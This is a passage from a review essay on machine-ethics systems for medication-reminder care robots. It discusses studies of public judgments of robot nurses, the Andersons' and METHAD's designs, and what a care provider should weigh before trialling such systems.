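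### How people judge a nurse who overrides a refusal

The people who would live with a care robot may judge it differently than ethicists do. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues began *Moral psychology of nursing robots* by interviewing 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, in nine care homes in southern Finland. An interviewer read each resident a story in which a robot nurse forcibly medicates a patient, then asked what they thought of it.

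Most residents reacted with aversion, fear or unease, mainly because the patient had lost control over her own treatment. Some focused so much on her loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Residents who still managed most of their daily lives felt more threatened than those who needed the most care, a few of whom supposed they would get used to anything.

The residents were divided about whether a human nurse would have been better. Some thought a human would be worse, because she would know exactly what she was doing. Others said they could ask her for her reasons or appeal to her sympathy. A 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. These answers give some support to the Andersons' case for machines that can justify themselves, and they come from the people such machines are supposed to benefit. But the residents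 also wanted to argue with the nurse and perhaps change her mind, which they could not do with a robot that merely cites a clause.

Laakasuo and colleagues then ran four experiments with members of the public. Each participant read one version of a story set in 2035, in which a patient refuses her medication. The doctor has told the nurse to make sure she takes it because she might otherwise be in danger, but the nurse has information suggesting that the drug isn't absolutely necessary. Depending on the version, the nurse is a human or a robot, and either forces the drug on the patient or respects her refusal. Participants rated the nurse's conduct from 1 to 7 on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane.

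The first experiment varied only the nurse and the decision. The others each added a further variation:

| Participants analysed | Setting | Added variation | Effect of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | Library in Espoo | None | – |
| 981 | Online | The nurse is good or bad at the job | People rated competent nurses higher overall |
| 267 | Library in Helsinki | The next day, the patient is unchanged or has died of a sudden illness | People rated every nurse lower after a death |
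| 500 | Online | The doctor is human or an AI | People approved more of respecting the refusal when the doctor was an AI |

In all four experiments, people judged a robot that forced the drug on the patient more harshly than a human who did so. The gap was about 0.6 to 1 point in the first three. When the nurse respected the refusal, ratings of robots and humans did not differ consistently. Participants also generally preferred respecting the refusal to overriding it. The exception was the incompetent human nurse, whom they rated 0.35 points higher for following the doctor's order than for ignoring it, presumably because they didn't trust her to know better.

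Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey an order for the sake of a principle such as respect for autonomy. They also mention a simpler explanation, that people just prefer humane treatment. This seems at least as plausible, because the story makes disobedience easy to approve of. The nurse has reason to think the patient can manage without the drug, so there is little reason to override the patient's refusal. A story in which the patient would certainly die without the drug would have been a much better test of how far the public's respect for autonomy goes.

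None of the Andersons' systems would force a drug on anyone. They take milder steps, such as giving another reminder or sending a message to the doctor, and the experiments did not include those steps. The results are more relevant to METHAD, which can in effect advise forced treatment, although a human would carry it out.

Laakasuo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged a robot that repeats its request differently from one that administers the drug by force. Those judgments also varied with the severity of the patient's condition, from mild vision impairment to acute schizophrenia. These findings fit the general design of the Andersons' systems, which grade both the intrusion and the harm, but they don't show that the public would choose the thresholds in the learned clauses.

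In *Humans and robots are nearly ethically equivalent*, Jorgenson, Willems and colleagues (2024) question an assumption behind this whole line of work, that designers can model a robot's ethical behaviour on what people consider ethical in a human. EthEl depends on this assumption because its principle came from a dilemma about human health workers. The paper's title suggests that the assumption is nearly right. The Finnish results are compatible with that, since robot and human nurses got similar ratings for respecting a refusal and moderately different ratings for forcing medication. But the difference appeared where a mistake would matter most, so designers who borrow a human standard should probably be stricter about letting a robot override anyone.

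Public ratings alone would be a poor standard for testing these systems. Participants rated nurses lower when the patient died, even though the story gave no sign that the nurse's decision had caused the death. A system trained on ratings from people who knew the outcome could learn to avoid good decisions that were followed, by chance, by bad outcomes.

### A better test

A more convincing test would keep the Andersons' basic idea of comparing a system's choices with people's, and change most of the details:

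1. People outside the project write the questions from real cases, including some in which the duties are nearly balanced and some that involve considerations the system doesn't have. The judges can propose an action that isn't on the list.
2. The developers finish the system before they see any of the questions. Health workers who had no part in building it then enter the facts, so that the test covers the scoring as well as the principle. With 100 new cases, a system that made no mistakes would probably have a true error rate below about 3%.
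3. Several ethicists with no connection to the project answer independently and give their reasons. The results show how often they agree with one another, how often a simple rule such as "always accept the refusal" would match them, and how serious each mismatch is. Reminding someone once too often is a much smaller mistake than ignoring a missed dose of insulin.
4. Patients and carers judge the same cases, before anyone tells them how the cases turned out, and the testers report their answers separately. If ethicists accept an alert to the doctor and most patients object to it, an average would hide the problem. Recruiting such judges is feasible. A pilot study listed on Pope's page at Bioethics Today had 11 older adults and nine family care partners interact with Sava, a humanoid robot for conversation and emotional support.
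5. The system then goes through a supervised trial against an ordinary reminder device. The testers record missed doses, harm, unnecessary alerts, how often doctors overrule the system, and how many patients ask to have it switched off.

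## Deciding whether such a system is fit for use

A hospital or care provider that adopted one of these systems today would probably be the first to try it with patients. No published study appears to describe a trial with patients, or routine use in a hospital, care home or private home.

| System | Furthest stage | What its builders tried it on |
|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | Prototype | The 18 possible cases of one dilemma |
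| EthEl | Prototype | Reminders and alerts for one patient |
| Nao | Public demonstration | Reminding, bringing medication, e-mailing the overseer |
| GenEth | Research tool | 28 questions answered by five ethicists |
| Later eldercare robot | Simulation and a physical robot | Choosing among six actions |
| METHAD | Proof of concept | 69 cases, mostly from textbooks |

The rest of the field had advanced no further by 2019, when the roboticist Alan Winfield wrote that no machine in real-world use reasoned from ethical principles and that only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed. His remarks appear in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which eight contributors, including the Andersons, respond to criticism of machine ethics.

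Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), wanted companies to stop developing such machines for sale until machine ethicists had given good reasons for building them. Winfield thought this premature because commercial development hadn't started. A provider can accept both points. There is no finished product to buy, and anyone who proposes a trial should have to show what the ethical principle adds to an ordinary reminder device.

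That may be hard to show. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that engineers make lawn mowers and lifts safe with guards and sensors, or limit where people use them, without giving the machines any moral reasoning. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, another of the eight, compares today's healthcare robots to cash machines. The programmers think about ethics and then write simple rules of the form "if these are the facts, do this". Rules of that kind could produce EthEl's fixed timetable.

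Fabio Fossa describes a case that safety rules would miss. A patient who is very weak but of sound mind decides to stop eating, and her robot keeps feeding her without hurting her. The feeding is safe, but it wrongs her because she has refused it. The example shows that somebody has to decide how a machine should respond to a refusal, but not that the machine has to decide this itself.

For routine use, then, the answer is no. A small trial could be reasonable, depending on how its organisers deal with the problems below.

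### Does anyone need it?

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published several short commentaries on METHAD in July 2022. The bluntest was *AIgorithmic Ethics* (Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou, 2022), which describes METHAD in its subtitle as "a technically sweet solution to a non-problem". A technically sweet project is one that people pursue because it is interesting to build. Sauerbrei and colleagues complain that METHAD's designers never explained why software was the right way to help people make ethical decisions, and they question what good it could do at best and what harm at worst.

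The designers had suggested that METHAD could help to train medical students, or give patients and relatives informal guidance on cases too minor for an ethics committee. One day, they thought, it might help in emergencies that required more decisions than people could make. They did not intend it to be used unsupervised in the foreseeable future. Their reply to the commentaries, *Clinical Ethics* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022), separates criticisms of how they developed METHAD from the more general question of whether anyone should use such systems.

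Researchers can build a system to find out whether it is possible, but a hospital needs evidence that it has a problem METHAD would solve. It could count how often its staff wanted advice from an ethics committee and couldn't get it in time, and look at what happened to the patients involved. METHAD learned to predict what committees would say, so at best it can match them, and it would be most useful where there is no committee to ask.

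Teaching seems the best of the suggested uses, because a student who disagrees with METHAD has to explain why, and no patient's treatment depends on the answer. Informal guidance is riskier, because METHAD agreed with its ethicists on only about three in four new cases, and a family using it for a case too minor for an ethics committee might have nobody to catch a mistake.

A hospital's good experience with other medical software wouldn't show that such a system is fit for use either. *Ethical Algorithmic Advice: Some Reasons to Pause and Think Twice*, a commentary, accepts that machine learning can help doctors detect disease and choose treatments, but notes that researchers have studied its use for ethical advice much less. Doctors can check a program's reading of a scan with a biopsy, but they have no comparable test for whether they should have accepted a patient's refusal of treatment.

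Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, are more sympathetic, since they build decision software themselves. Their software helps committees decide which researchers may use genetic and health data. Every applicant fills in the same form, the committee applies the same terms to each request, and an applicant who can see why a request failed can appeal more effectively. They consider this procedural fairness one of the strongest reasons for automating part of an ethical decision.

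MedEthEx's interview has some of the same merit, because every health worker would have to answer the same questions. But a hospital could get most of that benefit from a printed checklist.

The usual argument for care robots is that there aren't enough carers. The Andersons give the example of someone who wants to stay at home when no trained person is available to help. The shortage is a good reason to automate reminders. The Andersons would rightly add that a machine doing a carer's work should do it ethically, but a provider still has to ask whether a learned principle achieves this better than a few rules agreed with the patient.

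### People the principle leaves out

EthEl's three duties concern only the patient who is due a dose, but in a care home each alert also takes a nurse away from someone else. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 residents each take medication three times a day and the robot sends an alert for one dose in 20. If each of the six daily alerts takes a nurse 15 minutes, the home loses an hour and a half of nursing time a day. The principle doesn't take that time into account, or the discomfort of a resident who has to wait longer for help getting to the toilet.

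The learned clauses also don't cover a daughter who shares her mother's flat and wakes up whenever the robot speaks at night, or a resident who asks the staff not to tell his family that he has stopped taking a drug. These are ordinary problems in care work, and training cases about one patient's harm, benefit and autonomy can't settle them.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues similarly criticize METHAD for leaving questions of justice to its user. They argue that any such system that omits justice is unethical, because unequal access to care already affects the cases it will advise on.

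The designers' reluctance to choose a theory of justice seems right for a program meant for several countries. Hospitals normally have their own policies on costs and intensive-care beds, and can apply them separately. But staff may forget that METHAD's output leaves out these considerations. For example, an output of 0.8 in favour of continuing intensive care does not reflect the needs of another patient waiting for the bed.

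For a new kind of dilemma, the Andersons would derive a new principle with GenEth. To cover alerts in a care home, ethicists would have to agree on cases where one resident's missed pill must be weighed against another's delayed help, and the robot would need to know how busy the nurses were. Until someone does that work, a provider can keep the task narrow. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend the same for unpredictable machines in general. AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, can do no damage on a Go board, even though nobody can foresee its next move.

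The philosopher Erica Neely doubts that such limits will hold for machines with more general abilities. They could hold for a device that reminds one competent adult at home about one drug, but they would be much harder to maintain for a robot that moves around a care home, where other residents will talk to it and ask it for things.

### Whose agreement counts

The Andersons learn their principles from cases on which ethicists agree. Misselhorn doubts that ethics has experts in the sense that other fields do. Thoughtful people hold incompatible views of what makes a life good, and liberal democracies give them the right to do so. She also holds that a moral decision must be justified in light of the interests of the people it affects. In elder care, these are mainly the people who need care, their relatives and their carers, so a designer should ask them which values matter most to them.

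One objection is that people's preferences can adapt to bad circumstances. An old woman who feels useless may say that she doesn't want to bother the doctor, and a robot that acted on her answer would not call for help when she most needed it. Misselhorn recognises this problem but thinks it would be wrong to let experts decide for people instead. She would have researchers discuss such answers with people in interviews and focus groups rather than just record them.

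Ethicists are still useful because they notice when two verdicts conflict and know arguments that residents may never have heard. But even if they agree that a robot should notify a doctor about a missed dose, the provider won't know whether its residents would accept this. Rahimzadeh and colleagues likewise want the training data for such systems to include the values of patients, families and communities.

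The Andersons would keep people in charge where ethicists disagree. In 2019 they strengthened this limit, saying that a machine should not act autonomously in a domain at all if there is no consensus on the right behaviour in situations it might face there. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every care robot, since one disputed situation would be enough. A provider could more sensibly apply the limit to each type of decision. For example, the robot could remind a patient to take a pill, but a person would decide how to respond if the patient gives a considered refusal.

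Neely objects to waiting for agreement, because people have to act without it all the time. That is true, but a nurse who acts on a disputed view can listen to the patient's objections and change her mind. A robot will apply the same disputed rule to everyone until somebody changes it. So a provider should work with its residents to choose a default for disputed cases before the robot arrives. "Call a nurse" is the obvious choice, but it is not entirely neutral, because some residents will object to the call itself.

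### The fourth glass of wine

A dispute about wine raises the question of how much a doctor ought to decide through the instructions she gives a robot.

Suppose a care robot must decide whether to bring an elderly person the fourth glass of wine he has asked for, which would give him pleasure now but might be bad for him in the long run. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use this case to argue against the claim that moral machines would prevent people from using technology immorally. Byford quotes their challenge that anyone who wants robots to take part in such decisions must make it "very clear" how a good robot differs from a bad one.

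The Andersons reply that their method can resolve this kind of conflict. Respect for autonomy favours bringing the wine and the duty to prevent harm favours refusing, so the learned principle should determine which duty takes priority. They add that the doctor's input would be important. She might have told the robot to contact her if the patient drank more than a certain amount within a certain number of hours, because heavy drinking could be a sign of depression or could interact dangerously with his medication. In that case, the robot should contact her instead of bringing the wine.

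The learned principles are less help than this suggests, because two of them disagree. Suppose the wine will probably do some harm and give some pleasure. Bringing it scores −1 on harm and +1 on benefit, and refusing scores the reverse. On autonomy, refusing scores −1. Bringing the wine scores +2 if the request is fully autonomous and +1 if it isn't, though GenEth's scale stops at +1. (The Andersons did not publish these scores, and both principles come from other dilemmas.)

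| His request | MedEthEx's principle | GenEth's medication principle |
|---|---|---|
| Not fully autonomous | Refuse | Refuse |
| Fully autonomous | Bring the wine | Refuse |

The two principles conflict because only the MedEthEx principle protects a fully autonomous choice however great the harm. The Andersons' method doesn't determine which principle applies to wine. Someone would have to collect new cases, and ethicists might well disagree about them.

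The doctor's instruction removes the uncertainty, but only by deciding the case. The Andersons list being faithful to a doctor's instructions among their later robot's duties. Suppose that robot scored contacting her +1 on honouring commitments and bringing the wine −1. None of the ten clauses in its principle can favour an action that is two points worse on commitments, so the robot would contact her rather than bring the wine, however strongly autonomy supported bringing it.

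So the Andersons' answer moves the hard judgment to the doctor. She is the right person to say whether wine is dangerous with his tablets, but she has no special authority over how much risk a competent man should take for a pleasant evening. When she enters a limit, she decides both questions with one number, and she may have done so months earlier without asking him.

Neely thinks that whether the robot should bring its owner the wine depends on what the robot is for. If he uses it simply as an extra pair of hands, it should, since nobody would want an extendable grabber to check what it picks up. But if he has asked a care robot to look after his health, he has implicitly agreed to some paternalism, and the robot should probably refuse. She adds, however, that patients can withdraw from treatment, and that for someone in palliative care the pleasure may matter more than the harm.

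Poulsen would design the system so that well-being always takes priority over pleasure. This is simpler, but it builds in a ranking that many competent adults regularly reject in their own choices.

Neely's appeal to consent is the most useful part of this exchange for a provider, though agreeing to have a care robot is too vague to count as consent to how it handles every drink. The provider could separate the two questions that the doctor's limit combines. The doctor would say how much wine is dangerous with the patient's medication, and the patient would decide, in advance and while sober, whether the robot should refuse, warn him or bring the glass once he passed that amount. If he had never chosen, warning him and then bringing the wine would be closer to how most people would treat a competent friend.

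### Who answers for a missed alert

The Andersons don't think a robot can be morally responsible for what it does. They consider this an advantage, because they want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on the people who designed and built it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also cite scholars who want responsibility to stay with humans. But several people could be at fault when a patient misses an important dose and no doctor hears about it:

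| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The robot took a refusal for a swallowed pill | The designers |
| The learned clause set the threshold too high | The designers and the ethicists who supplied the cases |
| The doctor entered eight hours instead of four | The doctor, or a colleague who checked her entries |
| The alert reached an inbox that nobody read at night | The provider |
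| A nurse saw the alert and ignored it after a week of false alarms | The nurse, and whoever failed to correct the settings |

The designers are responsible for only some of the failures on this list. Before a trial starts, the provider should name the person who receives alerts at each hour and say how soon an unanswered alert goes to someone else. The robot should also record what the doctor entered, what it detected and what it sent. Otherwise nobody will be able to tell these failures apart afterwards.

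The provider also has to control who can change the program. In an experiment, Winfield and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by altering less than one line of code. Any robot can be hacked, but Winfield thinks ethical robots are unusually vulnerable because a few lines contain all their ethical rules. The Andersons' systems are easy to inspect because their principles are short and readable, but they would also be easy to sabotage for the same reason.

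Advisory systems raise a different problem, because a human makes the final decision and officially takes responsibility for it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins approve of Corti, which listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack. The operator still decides what to do. MedEthEx and METHAD also leave the decision to a person, but they recommend an answer to the moral question itself, whereas Corti supplies a fact relevant to the decision.

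A health worker may find such a recommendation hard to set aside. Rahimzadeh and colleagues warn that people may rely on these systems too much, and that the first piece of evidence people see can anchor their later judgments, however weak it is. They also cite Ben Green's argument that mistaken faith in human oversight can lend legitimacy to flawed software. A hospital could reduce the risk by having staff write down their own decision and reasons before they see the program's. It should also check how often they change their minds afterwards, and in which direction.

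Patients also need a way to question the system. Winfield thinks an elderly person should be able to ask her robot why it did something and get a plain answer. If the robot has ethical rules, she should also be able to ask what it would do if she fell or forgot her medicine. A provider could ask the robot these questions before placing it in anyone's home, and compare its answers with what it then does.

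### Fitting the robot to the person

Misselhorn would replace the single learned principle with a hybrid approach, in which the values are fixed but the robot learns to weigh them as its user does. She takes her framework from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who asks which capabilities people need for their well-being and are morally entitled to. These capabilities include life, bodily health, physical integrity, the use of one's mind and senses, and the chance to form one's own idea of a good life.

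The design would proceed in four steps:

1. Researchers interview older people about what matters to them in care, and use the capabilities to sort the answers into a list of values.
2. They write everyday scenarios in which those values conflict. For example, should the robot keep checking on someone who hasn't moved for a while? Should it send her medical data to a hospital all the time?
3. Programmers translate the scenarios into a form that the robot can use to recognise such conflicts and respond to them.
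4. Each user responds to the scenarios, and the robot builds a profile of that person's values.

The robot would also monitor itself, report faults to the user and switch itself off if it became unsafe. A provider would then need a backup for tasks such as reminding patients to take insulin.

The profile works well in the wine case. A man who ranks his independence far above his health would get a fourth glass, and a man who worries about his heart might get a warning. The list of capabilities doesn't settle which response is right, because it includes both health and living by one's own idea of a good life, but it does make it harder for a designer to forget either one.

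Misselhorn restricts her proposal to physically frail people who live at home and can still make basic decisions about their lives. She says it is not for care homes or for people with cognitive impairment. It also leaves out the values of relatives and carers, because she thinks people who can still decide should determine how others care for them. A hospital therefore couldn't use it as it stands, and a home-care provider could use it for only some of its clients.

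Poulsen combines personal settings with a fixed safety limit. His example is a wheelchair that normally drives itself but lets an impatient user take control. The wheelchair takes control back if she is about to hit something. He also reports a study with 102 participants that found a care robot adapted to each user's values acceptable and usable. The fixed limit works for the wheelchair because everyone agrees what a collision is. People often disagree about whether a missed dose of medication is a danger or a reasonable choice, so a designer can't always tell which decisions the limit should cover and which should be left to the user.

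Care ethics is a more radical alternative. Its proponents distrust general rules about duties and start from the relationship between a particular person who needs care and their carer. Poulsen comes close to this when he writes that good care depends on decisions made within that relationship as the situation unfolds. On this view, a refused pill is a reason to find out what is wrong. A carer who knows the patient may realise that she is angry about a cancelled visit or finds the tablet hard to swallow, neither of which would appear in a duty score.

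The Andersons think a robot can do without a human carer's feelings. They argue that emotions often lead people to behave badly, so it is better for a robot to follow a principle, provided it can recognise other people's feelings and take them into account. They also think it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into believing that a robot has feelings for them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins fear that the word "moral" already encourages this belief.

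A kind but exhausted carer can be short with a patient, and a robot won't be. But care ethicists would say that the patient also loses someone who knows her, and that better scoring can't replace that. A provider could address this concern by having the robot give reminders and a familiar carer handle refusals. The trial should then also measure whether the robot gives carers more time with patients or gives managers a reason to cut carers' visits.

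### When a refusal changes from day to day

People with mild cognitive impairment are among the most likely users of reminder robots and among the hardest to fit into any of these schemes. Suppose a woman with this condition takes a blood pressure tablet. On Monday she refuses it because it makes her dizzy, and says she would rather accept the risk. On Wednesday she refuses it because she believes she has already taken it. On Friday she takes it without comment.

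Under MedEthEx's principle, a health worker who recognises the difference between the two refusals should accept Monday's and challenge Wednesday's. EthEl would treat both the same way, because its score for autonomy doesn't change from day to day. METHAD can record degrees of capacity, but someone would have to assess the woman and enter a new value each time. None of the systems can detect on its own that Wednesday's refusal differs from Monday's.

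Bioethics Today describes a pilot study of the robot Sava, part of one team's research on robots for people with this condition. Nearly all interviewees thought such a robot could be valuable company for lonely people, though many worried that it might talk down to them. The study is a useful first step with real users, but it tested companionship and not decisions about refused medication.

For those decisions, the team suggests the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which judges a situation by the character of the person acting, the act itself and its likely results. Software would then express the judgment as what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. One of the model's advocates had already compared it with METHAD in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* (Coin and Dubljević, 2022).

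The team wants such a model to guide a robot when commands conflict, and to help it judge when to dispense medication that a patient hasn't asked for. Offering a pill to a patient who has forgotten it is fairly easy to justify, but giving it to one who has refused it is harder to justify. Weighing character, act and consequences won't show whether the patient understood what she was refusing.

The robot could at least ask her why. If she said she had already taken the tablet, the robot could show her that the compartment in her pill box was still full, and she might then take the tablet without anyone overriding her. If she gave another reason, the robot could pass her words to a nurse without trying to judge her capacity. A nurse who read "it makes me dizzy" would know to call the doctor about the drug.

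The provider could also ask the woman, on a day when she is thinking clearly, what she wants done on a bad day. She might agree to a phone call from her sister but not to a report to her doctor. Her answer would guide the staff, though it shouldn't bind her completely, since she may later change her mind for a good reason. If her wishes on Monday and Wednesday conflict and the drug is important, someone who knows her should go and talk to her.

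The system should not treat every refusal as a symptom, because someone with mild impairment can still have a good reason not to take a tablet. If the robot reports a patient whenever she says no, she may learn to say yes and put the pill in a drawer.
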